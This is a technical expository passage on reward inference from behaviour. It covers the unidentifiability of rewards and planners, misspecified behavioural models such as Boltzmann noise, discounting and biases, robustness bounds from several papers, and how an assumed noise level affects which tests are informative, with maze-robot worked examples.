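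Closing the gap would not rule out the sign-reversed pair, or pairs such as an exit goal with a planner that heads for the coin whenever its goal is the exit. That planner needs one more line of code, which a simplicity prior penalizes. If the line takes 20 bits, the pair starts out about a million times less probable than the straightforward one. However, these odds depend on the programming language, and no observation can change them, because both pairs predict the same behavior.

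### Testing the other premises

The size of c matters for the same reason. The number of possible programs doubles with each added bit of length, so if c is large, many other pairs could also be within c bits of the simplest one. A NeurIPS referee raised this objection to an earlier draft and asked for an upper bound on c.

Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that the theorem fails in some languages, such as one in which the single character "0" stands for the reasonable pair and every other pair has an extremely long description. They therefore restrict the result to languages that can briefly express a few basic operations, such as negating a function, finding a maximum and applying a planner to a reward. Ordinary programming languages meet this condition. A language designed to give all reasonable pairs short descriptions would escape the theorem, but its designer would first have to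 know which pairs are reasonable.

Armstrong and Mindermann do not formally define "reasonable" in their argument. They use it to mean compatible with human judgments about rationality, and they remark that a formal definition would probably solve the problem by itself, since an algorithm could then search for the pair that best fits it. Without such a definition, their claim that reasonable pairs are not simple has no proof, unlike their claim that degenerate pairs are simple.

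Another possible solution is to count computing time as well as program length. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider adding either the running time or its logarithm to the length. Neither measure penalizes the indifferent pair, whose planner runs the robot's policy once and ignores the reward. The greedy pair seems slower, because its planner has to run the policy once for every available action to find the one that is rewarded. But it can also avoid the penalty if its planner may read the reward's source code. The planner checks whether the code has the form "run this policy and return 1 if the action matches", and if so, it runs the policy once and copies its action.

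Limiting the complexity of only the reward or only the planner doesn't help either, because the zero reward and the greedy planner are both about as simple as possible. Requiring the reward and planner to be equally complex would exclude the degenerate pairs in the table, but it would still allow a mixture that uses the indifferent pair in some states and the greedy pair in the rest, with the states divided so that their complexities match.

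### What assumptions can exclude

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about the reward or the planner that don't follow from observation. People regularly agree about what someone wants and where that person went wrong, so they must share some such assumptions.

The Boltzmann model is one such assumption. It makes a better action more probable than a worse one, which excludes the sign-reversed and anti-greedy pairs. Under a reward of zero, it predicts an even split between left and right, so a robot that keeps turning left rules out the zero reward. The model doesn't exclude a reward for whatever the robot does, as the log-policy example showed. To exclude that, the observer must also restrict the rewards, for instance to those that depend only on objects and distances. An observer who considers only the coin and the exit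 has made both assumptions without learning either from the robot's behavior.

When an observer knows the agent's planner, errors can even be useful evidence about its goal. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which two rewards of different sizes lie near a hole. A rational agent moves away from the hole whichever reward it values more, so the observer can't infer its preference from its behavior. An optimistic agent takes the risk and goes for the larger reward, so an observer who knows about the optimism can infer the preference from the direction it moves.

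A wrong assumption about an agent's errors can be worse than no assumption. Suppose a student expects a paper to take two weeks, starts it a month early and still misses the deadline because the estimate was too low. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) point out that an observer who attributes this to a weakness for immediate rewards might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night.

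### Learning the planner from examples

Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data instead of assuming it. To get around Theorem 1, they assumed that the agent plans the same way in similar environments, and they made one further assumption in each of two methods. In the first method, the observer knows the agent's reward in some tasks, learns the planner from those and uses it to infer the reward in the others. In the second, the observer knows no rewards but assumes that the agent is close to optimal. The planner starts as an imitation of an optimal agent, and training adjusts it and the rewards together to fit the observed behavior.

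They tested both methods on 12 simulated agents in mazes of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried rewards or penalties. One agent was optimal. Others discounted the future inconsistently, planned only a few steps ahead, or expected their moves to succeed more or less often than they really did. Each also had a version with Boltzmann noise. The score is the reward obtained by planning optimally for the inferred goal, as a percentage of the maximum:

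| Method | Average of 12 agents | Optimal agent | Agent with Boltzmann noise only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume an optimal agent | 67 | 87 | 9 |
| Assume a Boltzmann agent | 80 | 74 | 91 |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 90 | 87 | 91 |
| Learn the planner, starting from optimality | 85 to 86 | 86 to 89 | 88 to 91 |
| Learn the planner with no starting point | −4 to 3 | −4 to 3 | −3 to 3 |
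| Exact planning, nearly optimal agent assumed | 72 | 98 | 9 |

Where the table gives a range, Shah and colleagues trained the planner and the rewards in two ways, either together or in alternation.

Learning the planner beat both fixed assumptions on average. The method with no starting point illustrates the theorem. Its inferred rewards were useless, but one version of it predicted the optimal agent's moves in new mazes better than any other method, with 72 percent correct compared with 64 percent for the best version that started from optimality. Choosing the method with the best predictions would therefore have meant choosing one that had learned nothing useful about the goal.

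All the methods except the last used a neural network that only approximates planning. With exact planning and the right assumption, the score for the optimal agent rose to 98, and Shah and colleagues conclude that the approximation lowered scores more than learning the biases raised them. But this holds only when the assumption is right. The same exact planner scored 9 with the noisy agent, and its average was lower than that of either learning method.

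The biases did little damage in agents without noise, where exact planning scored between 87 and 99. A biased agent often still reached the best square, and an observer who knows that square can score well without knowing much else about the reward. The experiment is therefore a weak test of whether an observer can recover the goal itself.

Learning from known rewards still requires normative assumptions, because someone has to say what the agent wanted in those tasks. Shah and colleagues suggest that we often know what people want. When the agent is a trained network, a wrong label spoils the learned planner just as it spoils the calibration of β. If developers label an exit-seeking robot's runs as attempts to reach the coin, inference with the learned planner will identify the coin as the goal every time the robot goes to the exit.

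### Evidence from inside the agent

Two agents with the same policy can work differently inside. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, Bob is betting confidently, and she calls. She may want to win money and have calculated from the cards that she is probably ahead. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. In this situation the two goals are exact opposites. Inspecting her decision procedure would show which goal she has, because she estimates her chances from the cards in the first case and from Bob's behavior in the second.

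But this works only if the observer knows what the parts of the procedure represent. A variable named "probability of winning" may hold something else, and a brain or a neural network has no variable names. The observer has to make further assumptions to identify the parts, but can test them by changing the agent's internals and watching what happens. The theorem doesn't cover such experiments, because it assumes that the observer sees only the policy.

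Asking the agent what it wants doesn't avoid the theorem's limit, because an answer is also behavior. A planner that produces the robot's turns can also produce its statements. A training process that scores only what a network does also can't favor a robot that maximizes a reward over one that minimizes the negative of that reward. Knowing which internal mechanisms training tends to produce could give us reason to favor one over the other, but that is evidence from outside the robot's behavior.

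### Beliefs as a third unknown

Armstrong and Mindermann count an agent's beliefs as part of its planner. Even if the observer knows both the agent's goal and how rationally it acts, unknown beliefs can make its behavior in a new situation unpredictable. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculate how far an observer can still predict that behavior. Their agent maximizes expected utility under its own model of the world, and the observer can see the utility it receives. The agent is *grounded*, meaning that it is right about the effects of its decisions in the environment where the observer has watched it.

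Their example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments 0 and 1. In its original environment, treatment 1 helps 60 percent of patients and treatment 0 helps 40 percent. Blood pressure has two possible levels, and 40 percent of patients are at level 1. For these patients, treatment 1 always works and treatment 0 works half the time. A hospital now wants to use the system for patients who take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at level 1.

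The original data don't settle which treatment is better for the new patients, although treatment 1 looks like the obvious choice. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that both fit those data exactly but give different results for the new patients. In the first, treatment 1 would help 80 percent of them and treatment 0 would help 20 percent. In the second, treatment 1 would help 40 percent and treatment 0 would help 80 percent. Both models are possible because patients who are naturally at level 1 may differ from patients whom a drug has put there. The observer can't tell which model the AI has learned, and so can't predict which treatment it will choose.

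The original data do limit the possibilities. They settle what happens at level 1 for the 40 percent of patients who were already there, and leave the other 60 percent open. At worst, treatment 1 helps only the first group, which is 40 percent of all patients. At best, treatment 0 helps half of the first group and everyone else, which is 80 percent. The AI may therefore believe that treatment 1 is worse by as much as 40 percentage points. In general, the smallest advantage that the AI could attribute to treatment d over treatment d* is

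P_d(level 1 and success) + P_d*(level 1 and failure) − 1

When this is above zero, the observer can rule out d*. With the same success rates at level 1, that happens when more than two thirds of the original patients are at level 1. A prediction is safer when the new situation occurred more often in the old environment.

Watching the agent in several environments narrows the range further, provided it is grounded in all of them. But Bellot and colleagues prove that if the agent learns that something about blood pressure has changed but not what, its past behavior doesn't rule out any decision.

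The analysis also covers an observer who does not know the AI's goal. If the AI has learned its own notion of health, which counts at least 90 percent of the recorded successes as successes, it may see treatment 1 as worse by up to 64 percentage points instead of 40. If the observer assumes no connection between the recorded utility and the AI's own, the figure rises to 100, and the observer can infer nothing about choices in the new environment from behavior in the old one. Imperfect rationality has a similar effect. If the AI reliably notices only differences above some threshold, the guaranteed advantage must exceed that threshold before the observer can rule anything out.

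The same problem affects tests of the maze robot. If the experimenter moves the coin away from the exit and the robot goes to the exit anyway, it may want the exit, or it may want the coin and believe the coin is still there. The observer could watch what the robot does on arrival. A robot that expected the coin might keep searching, while one that wanted the exit should have no reason to. But this test also needs an assumption about the planner, since a robot that never had to search in training may not know how.

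## How wrong the model can be before the inferred goal is wrong

An observer who has to assume a model of an agent's behavior will almost always assume one that is somewhat wrong, and how much this matters depends on the error. If a maze robot slips more often than expected, the observer may still identify its goal. But an observer who expects the robot to plan further ahead than the few steps it does can become convinced of the wrong goal.

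### Two standards of success

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the problem with two functions. The first, f, is the observer's behavioral model. The second, g, is the process that actually turns the agent's reward into behavior. An agent with the true reward R* follows the policy g(R*). Given unlimited data, the observer settles on a reward R_H that would produce the same policy under the assumed model:

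f(R_H) = g(R*)

Write R₁ ≡ R₂ if two rewards are close enough for the observer's purposes. The model f is then *robust to misspecification* with g if four conditions hold:

1. If f(R₁) = g(R₂), then R₁ ≡ R₂.
2. f can produce every policy that g can produce.
3. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), then R₁ ≡ R₂.
4. f and g are different.

The result depends mostly on the first condition, which requires any reward the observer infers to be close enough to the true one. The second ensures that the observer never sees behavior that is impossible under the model. The third requires the model to succeed when it is correct, and the fourth requires the model to be wrong.

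Skalse and Abate use two standards for whether R_H is close enough to R*. The weaker standard requires the two rewards to have the same optimal policies in the environment where the observer watched the agent. The stronger one requires them to rank all policies there in the same order. Two rewards meet the stronger standard exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, a positive scale factor, and shifts of reward among an action's possible outcomes that leave the action's expected reward unchanged.

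Suppose a robot wants the coin but, through lapses, turns the wrong way in 5 percent of runs in both test A and test B. An observer who assumes a Boltzmann model with β = 2.94 infers that turning left is better by 1 unit in both tests, but the true advantage is 1 unit in test A and 4 in test B. The inferred reward still favors left, the correct turn, in both tests, so it meets the weaker standard. It fails the stronger standard because it can rank policies wrongly. If two policies face each test once, and the first always errs in test A and never in test B, while the second never errs in test A but errs half the time in test B, the first loses 1 unit of true reward and the second loses 2 on average. The first is therefore better, but under the inferred reward the losses are 1 and 0.5, so the second looks better.

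### What each model tolerates

| Assumed model | Errors tolerated under the weaker standard | Errors tolerated under the stronger standard |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect optimality | None | None, and the model fails even when correct |
| Boltzmann | Any agent that gives every action some probability and the optimal ones the most | Only a wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, with no simple description | Only a wrong β |

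Most of these results follow from one lemma. If f meets the third condition, it is robust to g exactly when g(R) = f(t(R)) for some function t that replaces each reward with an equivalent one. The agent must then behave as the assumed model predicts for some reward equivalent to its true one.

A model that assumes perfect optimality tolerates no error. Rewards with the same optimal policies make the same actions optimal, so the only g that passes is f itself. Even when the model is correct, it fails the stronger standard, because optimal behavior doesn't show how bad the other actions are.

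Rescaling is the only change in reward allowed by the stronger standard that affects a Boltzmann agent's policy, and it acts like a change in β. Under that standard, the observer can therefore be wrong only about β, though the error can be a different factor for each reward. The weaker standard allows many more kinds of error. It covers the lapsing robot and a robot whose β varies from state to state, but not the robot that keeps taking a route 5 centimeters too long.

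It also doesn't cover every agent that maximizes causal entropy. In the earlier example of the ledge and the courtyard, such an agent took the courtyard in 60 percent of runs, although the ledge was worth 1 unit more. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 1 will conclude that the courtyard is worth about 0.4 units more than the ledge.

The opposite mix-up can also lead to the wrong goal. If the courtyard is worth 6 units and the ledge 5, a Boltzmann-rational agent takes the courtyard in 73 percent of runs. An observer who assumes causal entropy credits the courtyard with a bonus of 1.39 units for its four equally good moves. That bonus exceeds the agent's apparent preference of 1 unit, so the observer concludes that the ledge is better. Skalse and Abate place causal entropy between the other two models in robustness, but they found no intuitive way to describe which agents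 it is robust to under the weaker standard.

Both standards apply only to a single environment, so they are easier to meet than they sound. In the earlier example, the robot that wanted the coin with β = 2 behaved just like one that wanted the gem with β = 1. Both objects lay to the left, so the two goals rank policies identically in that maze, and an observer who infers the gem makes no mistake by the stronger standard. In a maze with the gem on the right, the same inference gives the wrong prediction. Skalse and Abate prove that none of the three models can guarantee the right optimal policies once the environment's dynamics or the discount factor change, even if the model is correct.

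### Small errors, wrong discount rates and wrong dynamics

Under an all-or-nothing standard, a slightly wrong reward counts the same as a completely wrong one. Skalse and Abate (2024) therefore add a definition that uses a distance d between rewards. The model f is *ε-robust* to g if d(R₁, R₂) is at most ε whenever f(R₁) = g(R₂), with the third condition changed in the same way. If d is zero exactly when two rewards are equivalent, 0-robustness is the same as the earlier definition.

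A slightly wrong model can still give a very wrong reward if the distance between rewards ignores scale, as it must when rewards that rank policies identically count as the same. If all the stakes in test A are divided by 1,000, then at β = 1 the robot turns left with probability 0.50025 when it wants the coin and 0.49975 when it wants the exit. The two goals still favor opposite turns, so they are as far apart as before, but an error of 0.0005 in the predicted probability is enough to make the observer mistake one for the other. Fixing the scale in advance helps. With the original stakes and only these two candidates, the robot's rate of left turns would have to differ from the prediction by 0.23 before the observer favored the wrong goal.

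Behavioral models also include a discount factor and the effects of each action. Skalse and Abate prove that getting either wrong can make the inferred goal wrong, even under the weaker standard. The result applies to the three models above and to any other in which shaping and shifts among outcomes leave the agent's behavior unchanged. They found the result for the discount factor surprising because researchers usually choose it somewhat arbitrarily and often can't establish afterwards which one the agent used.

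A small case shows how this happens. A robot with β = 1 turns left at a junction in 73 percent of runs, so left must be better by 1 unit. The right-hand corridor is worth 0. The left-hand corridor may have a cost b on entry and a payment X one step later. The observer assumes a discount factor of 0.99, and the robot's is really 0.95. Any b and X that satisfy −b + 0.99X = 1 fit the observed behavior perfectly:

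| Inferred reward for the left-hand corridor | Value at 0.99 (assumed) | Value at 0.95 (true) |
|---|---|---|
| No entry cost, then 1.01 units | 1 | 0.96 |
| Entry cost of 100, then 102.02 units | 1 | −3.08 |

An observer who settles on the second reward has the robot's preference backwards. A smaller error in the discount factor can still cause this mistake if the cost and payment are large enough. If the error is 0.001, the payment has to exceed 1,000 units. Skalse and Abate expected that nearly correct discount factors would lead to similar optimal policies, and left the question for later work. The example suggests that their expectation holds only if the rewards are limited in size.

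A wrong model of the dynamics causes the same problem. Suppose the observer thinks a left turn fails 10 percent of the time, but it actually fails 20 percent of the time. If the reward is 11 units for success and −89 for failure, the turn averages 1 unit under the observer's assumption and −9 in reality.

These theorems assume unlimited data and allow every conceivable reward. Restricting the candidate rewards makes little difference to which errors a model tolerates among them, but it can remove the counterexamples behind a negative result. For example, an observer who considers only the coin and the exit has already ruled out the entry cost of 100. If only a single transition can carry a reward, the discount factor no longer affects which policies are optimal, and a wrong one can be harmless. Limited data can make an otherwise harmless error matter. A wrong β does no harm with unlimited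 data, but after ten runs of test A it could still make the observer nearly certain that the careless robot wanted the exit.

### An agent whose preferences change with time

One well-studied departure from the standard models is hyperbolic discounting. Psychologists find that people weight a reward t steps away by 1/(1 + kt), whereas the exponential discounting used so far weights it by γᵗ. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) builds behavioral models for such agents.

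The difficulty is that a hyperbolic discounter changes its mind. In their example, k is 1, buying a gym membership has a value of −1, exercising one step later has a value of −16, and the benefits one step after that have a value of 30. Before the purchase, the agent values the whole plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it wants to buy the membership. After buying it, the agent values exercising at −16 + 30/2 = −1 and would rather go home.

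Skalse and Abate distinguish three ways an agent can handle preferences that reverse over time. A *resolute* agent keeps to its original plan and exercises. A *naive* agent expects to follow through, buys the gym membership and then goes home. A *sophisticated* agent foresees its change of mind and never buys. Applying the Boltzmann formula to the values each agent uses gives three noisy models. The distinction disappears under exponential discounting, the only kind under which preferences never reverse. If an observer sees the naive agent buy a membership and go home, and assumes the agent is optimal and discounts exponentially, the observer has to conclude that the agent doesn't mind paying for memberships.

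Even an observer who knows the right model of a hyperbolic agent may be unable to work out from its behavior what it would choose if it were patient. For example, with k = 1, the agent values a reward one step away at half its full value. Adding a cost of 10 units for entering a corridor and a payment of 20 units on the next step therefore doesn't change its choices. For a patient agent with a discount factor of 0.9, the same change makes the corridor 8 units more attractive. Skalse and Abate prove that this problem arises in nearly every environment where runs have a bounded length. They did not study an observer who assumes the wrong discount function.

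### When biases help and when they mislead

Hyperbolic discounting is one of eight departures from rationality that *Human irrationality* describes as changes to a single equation. A rational agent can compute the value of each state by repeating the Bellman update until the values settle:

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [ R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ]

The sum is over the possible next states s′. Each bias alters one part of it.

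| Bias | Change to the update |
|---|---|
| Boltzmann noise | An average that favors better actions replaces the maximum |
| Illusion of control | P becomes Pⁿ, rescaled to add up to 1 |
| Optimism or pessimism | P gains a factor of exp(ω × value of the outcome), also rescaled |
| Prospect bias | A reward of size r counts as log(1 + r), and losses weigh c times as much |
| Extremal bias | The agent cares about the best moment of a run instead of the total |
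| Myopic discounting | A lower γ |
| Myopic planning | The agent runs only h rounds of the update |
| Hyperbolic discounting | (R + V) / (1 + kV) replaces R + γV |

The main experiment used 20 random environments, each with ten states, two actions and 64 candidate rewards. An observer who knew the agent's exact bias computed the posterior over the rewards from runs of 3, 15 or 30 steps. Given enough data, every bias except prospect bias had some strength at which the agent revealed more about its reward than a rational agent did. With 30 steps, the most informative agent was an optimist (ω = 3.16), followed by one that underestimated its control over events (n = 0.1) and a Boltzmann agent (β = 10). The comparison used the best strength for each bias, so it doesn't imply that a typical biased agent is more informative.

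Suppose an agent chooses between an action worth θ units, where θ is 1, 2 or 3, and an action worth nothing. A rational agent always takes the first action, whatever θ is. A Boltzmann agent with β = 1 takes it in 73, 88 or 95 percent of trials, respectively, so an observer with enough data can infer θ, but only if the observer knows β.

A driving simulation gave similar results. The observer had four candidate rewards, which differed in how much weight they put on keeping up speed, so there were 2 bits to learn. A driver that planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars under all four rewards, so its behavior revealed less than 0.01 bits. A driver that planned only three steps ahead swerved off the road to overtake when the reward put enough weight on speed, so its behavior revealed about 1 bit.

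The benefit disappears when the observer gets the bias wrong. *Human irrationality* also tested an observer who assumed a Boltzmann agent with β = 10 whatever the true bias was. This observer's inferences could be worse than the prior alone. The score was the negative logarithm of the posterior probability of the true reward. The choice of β probably explains part of the poor result, because a β of 10 makes an observer confident and this score heavily penalizes confident mistakes. Fitting β would have reduced the error for some of these biases, as it did for the myopic agents described earlier.

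*Human irrationality* illustrates the problem with a gridworld in which an agent crosses a 5-by-5 sheet of ice with holes and two reward squares, each worth between 0 and 4 units. The agent is myopic and plans at most four steps ahead. Only the bottom reward is within four steps, so the agent heads for it however large the top reward is.

Suppose the top reward is worth 4 units and the bottom reward 1, a run ends at the first reward the agent reaches, and there are no slips or discounting. An observer who knows about the myopia learns from the agent's path that the bottom reward isn't zero, but learns nothing about the top one. Another observer assumes a Boltzmann agent with β = 10. One square from the bottom reward, the agent could still have turned back and collected 4 units. With these rewards, the Boltzmann model makes stepping onto the bottom reward e³⁰ (about 10 trillion) times less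 probable than turning back. If both rewards were worth 1 unit, the two moves would be equally probable. The observer therefore becomes almost certain that the top reward isn't much larger than the bottom one, which is false. Further runs strengthen this conclusion because the agent makes the same mistake each time.

An imperfect model of the bias may be enough to infer the goal. In many of the simulations, an observer who assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength did much better than one who assumed Boltzmann noise. Confusing the two kinds of myopia, a low discount factor and a short planning horizon, also did less harm than assuming no myopia. These results are compatible with the theorem that no standard model is robust to a wrong discount factor, because the theorem concerns the worst case over all rewards, while the simulated observers chose from a few dozen rewards.

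### When a better model guarantees a better inference

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) looked for conditions under which improving the behavioral model is sure to improve the inferred reward. They describe a reward by a list of numbers θ and measure the inference error by the squared distance between the inferred list θ̃ and the true list θ*. They measure the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the actions the agent takes, of the logarithm of the ratio of each action's true probability to its predicted probability. The divergence is zero for a perfect model.

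Hong and colleagues' first result is discouraging for agents with continuous actions, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any assumed model and any dataset, they construct an agent whose policy is as close to the model as one likes, in every state and for every reward, but whose inferred reward has a squared error of more than half the largest possible value. The agent overrates a tiny interval around each action in the dataset. These intervals are so narrow that the policy hardly changes overall, yet they contain all the data. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, since someone would have to design the agent's bias around data the observer has already collected.

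The second result is a bound:

average of ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × (KL divergence at the true reward)

It requires the logarithm of each action's probability to curve downward everywhere as θ changes, by at least some fixed amount c > 0. Roughly, if raising a reward has made an action less likely, raising it further can't make the action more likely again. Hong and colleagues give an example where this fails, a 3-by-3 grid in which moving up is best when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

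They assume this curvature in both the true policy and the model. With unlimited data, it is enough for the model to have it, and the proof is short. Let L(θ) be the average of −log(predicted probability) over the agent's actions. The observer picks the θ̃ that minimizes L, so the curvature gives

(c/2) × ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ L(θ*) − L(θ̃)

L(θ) equals the KL divergence at θ plus a term that doesn't depend on θ. That term cancels on the right-hand side, and since a divergence is never negative, what remains is at most the divergence at θ*. Multiplying by 2/c gives the bound.

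Suppose θ, the advantage of turning left in test A, is between −2 and 2, and the observer assumes a Boltzmann model with β = 1. The robot's true advantage is 1 and its β is also 1, but it picks at random in 10 percent of runs. It therefore turns left in 70.8 percent of runs instead of 73.1 percent, and the observer infers an advantage of 0.89. The KL divergence is 0.0013 and c is 0.105, so the bound allows an error of up to 0.16, compared with the actual error of 0.11.

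This bound is consistent with the fact that a tiny error in the model can reverse a goal, because the two results measure different things. Advantages of 0.001 and −0.001 favor opposite turns, but they differ by only 0.002, and Hong and colleagues measure that numerical difference. The bound also requires that the behavior determine θ uniquely. In the discounting example it doesn't, because the observer could raise the entry cost and the payment together without changing the predictions. The curvature in that direction is zero, so c is zero and the bound doesn't apply.

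For a wrong discount factor, Hong and colleagues show that the KL divergence is at most

2 × (number of actions) × R_max × |γ̃ − γ*| / [ (1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*) ]

where R_max is the largest possible reward and γ̃ and γ* are the assumed and true discount factors. The limit on rewards is what rules out costs of 100 and payments of 102. But the guarantee is weak. With two actions, rewards of at most 1 unit, and discount factors of 0.95 and 0.9, the formula gives 40. The divergence between a robot that turns left 73 percent of the time and one that does so 27 percent of the time is only 0.46. To bring the bound down to that level near γ = 0.95, the observer would have to know the discount factor to within about 0.0003. They derive a similar bound for wrong dynamics.

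Their experimental results were more encouraging than these bounds. In three small gridworlds, the simulated agent underestimated either how often it would slip or how much the future mattered. In every case, a small divergence meant a small error in the inferred reward. The same was true in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad, when the simulated pilots misjudged their thrusters or hadn't finished training.

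Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a network to imitate them. The players tended not to allow for gravity and often crashed before reaching the pad. The observer's model mixed the imitation with a near-optimal pilot, and the observer inferred the pad's position more accurately as the imitation's share grew. This is encouraging, but the model improved because it included more of the behavior it had to explain. A researcher who adds one plausible bias to a model has no such assurance of getting closer to the truth. The observer also had to infer only one number in each of these experiments, which leaves little room for the ambiguities that cause the worst failures. Hong and colleagues warn that relying on the bound when its conditions fail could lead to a catastrophically bad inference without anyone noticing.

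### Visible and hidden error

An observer who distrusts a precise model can assume less about the agent. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe what this gains and what it loses. Each assumption about the agent leaves a *feasible set* F, which contains all the rewards that fit the behavior. They recommend choosing the estimate x with the smallest worst-case error over that set:

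min over x of [ max over R in F of error(R, x) ]

When the unknown is a single number, x is the midpoint of the feasible range, and the worst-case error is half the range's width. Most existing methods in effect pick an arbitrary point from the range, which can be twice as far off.

Take a robot that wants the coin and lapses in test B, so that it turns left in 95 percent of runs. The true advantage of the left turn is 4 units. The observer knows only that the advantage lies between −10 and 10, and can make any of five assumptions about the robot:

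| Assumption | Feasible advantages | Estimate | Worst-case error under the assumption | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loses at most 0.5 units per run on average | −0.53 to 10 | 4.74 | 5.26 | 0.74 |
| Loses at most 0.1 units per run on average | −0.11 to 2 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 3.05 |
| Boltzmann, β = 1 | 2.94 | 2.94 | 0 | 1.06 |
| Boltzmann, β = 2.94 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Perfect optimality | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

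Only the first assumption is true, since the robot loses 0.2 units per run. Its feasible range contains the right answer but is too wide to show which turn is better. The last three assumptions each give a single wrong value with no indication of uncertainty. Perfect optimality gives the worst estimate, because the robot sometimes turns right and an observer who believes it never errs must conclude that the two turns are equally good.

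A stricter assumption always shrinks the feasible set, and with it the worst-case error. But a stricter assumption is also more likely to be false, and the observer can't calculate the error that results if it is. Lazzati and Metelli would rather collect more data, for instance by watching the agent in another environment. If that isn't possible, they accept a stricter assumption as long as it seems realistic. If no realistic assumption makes the worst-case error small enough, they conclude that the observer can't answer the question with the data.

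## How the assumed noise changes which tests look informative

An observer uses the behavioral model first to choose which test to run and then to interpret the result. A wrong β can therefore make a weak test look better than a strong one before the observer has any data.

### Tests A and B at different noise levels

In test A, the coin goal favors a left turn by 1 unit and the exit goal favors a right turn by 1 unit. The two predictions are mirror images, so they average one half at every β, and the formula for expected information gain reduces to

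EIG(A) = 1 − h(p), where p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β))

In test B, the coin goal favors left by 4 units and the exit goal favors neither turn:

EIG(B) = h( (q + ½) / 2 ) − ½ [ h(q) + 1 ], where q = 1 / (1 + exp(−4β))

| β | Test A (bits) | Test B (bits) | Better test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.007 | 0.027 | B |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.26 | B |
| 1.4 | 0.28 | 0.30 | B |
| 1.5 | 0.31 | 0.30 | A |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.31 | A |

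The ranking flips at a β of about 1.45, where both tests are worth 0.30 bits.

When the assumed noise is low, the most informative tests are those in which the goals predict opposite turns. In test A, a careful robot turns left if it wants the coin and right if it wants the exit, so one turn leaves little doubt about its goal. In test B, it turns left if it wants the coin but may turn either way if it wants the exit. A right turn then rules out the coin, but if the two goals are equally likely, only a quarter of runs end that way. The rest end in a left turn, which favors the coin by only 2 to 1. Test B therefore gives at most 0.31 bits of information about the goal, however careful the robot is.

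With a lot of noise, the size of the value difference matters most. At low β, the probability of a left turn is roughly ½ + βΔ/4, where Δ is the advantage of turning left. The gap between the two predictions then depends only on how far apart the two advantages are, which gives

EIG ≈ β² (Δ_coin − Δ_exit)² / (32 ln 2)

The advantages differ by 2 units in test A and by 4 in test B. Because the formula squares this difference, test B is about four times as informative as test A. It no longer matters whether the goals favor opposite turns.

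At β = 0.2, the observer needs about 270 runs of test A to reduce the chance of naming the wrong goal to 5 percent, but only about 70 runs of test B. At β = 5, a single run of test A identifies the right goal 99.3 percent of the time, and the observer would need seven runs of test B to do as well. An observer who chooses a test using the wrong β can therefore need several times as many runs, whether the assumed β is too high or too low.

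### Reading the result with the wrong β

Suppose the robot's β is 0.2 but the observer assumes it is 5. The observer picks test A, expecting to gain 0.94 bits. The observer then reads a turn in either direction as evidence of 148 to 1, when the correct ratio is 1.22 to 1. After one run, the observer is 99.3 percent sure of a goal that is wrong 45 percent of the time.

To compare this harm with that of choosing a poor test, we can score the observer by the base-2 logarithm of the probability they give to the true goal. On average, a test raises this score by exactly its EIG if the model is right, but can lower it if the model is wrong. The table shows the average change after one run for an observer who may use the wrong β to choose the test, to read the result, or both. The wrong β is 5 when the true β is 0.2, and vice versa.

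| β used to choose | β used to read | True β = 0.2 | True β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | +0.027 (test B) | +0.94 (test A) |
| Wrong | Right | +0.007 (test A) | +0.31 (test B) |
| Right | Wrong | −3.9 (test B) | +0.14 (test A) |
| Wrong | Wrong | −2.3 (test A) | +0.12 (test B) |

An observer who assumes too high a β for a careless robot is better off running no test, and choosing the better test makes the error worse. A robot that wants the coin and has a β of 0.2 turns right in 31 percent of runs of test B, and an observer who assumes a β of 5 treats each of these turns as evidence favoring the exit by 240 million to 1. When the assumed β is too low, the observer loses most of the information in a single run, but the average change is still positive and further runs make up the loss.

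The observer can't detect this error from the EIG, because they calculate it with the same wrong model. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* points out that the EIG can then lead the observer to favor designs that look highly informative but yield less information than expected.

### Choosing among kinds of feedback

Ghosal and colleagues studied the same two uses of β in simulations where the observer could ask a person for a demonstration, a comparison or a stop decision, and always chose the request with the highest EIG.

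Demonstrations were the most informative when the person's β was high, as one might expect given that the person picks from every possible path. When β was low, comparisons were more informative, even though the person was equally rational in both kinds of feedback.

Ghosal and colleagues explain the reversal with a toy example. A person cares about one of N topics, either positively or negatively, and the observer knows neither the topic nor the sign. Each topic has two extreme options, one very good and one very bad for someone who cares about it, and a larger number of mild ones. In a demonstration, the person can pick any option on any topic. A careless person picks almost at random and usually lands on something mild or irrelevant, which tells the observer little. A comparison offers only the two extreme options on one topic, so the person can't pick a mild one, but the observer has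 only a 1 in N chance of asking about the right topic. Comparisons are always more informative when there is only one topic, but with several, which type is more informative can depend on β. In the case they plot, the switch comes at a β of about 1.

An observer of the maze robot must similarly decide whether to let it roam or make it choose at a junction. If the robot is careful, letting it roam shows which thing in the maze it wants most. A careless robot mostly wanders, so the observer may learn more by giving it two options with very different values.

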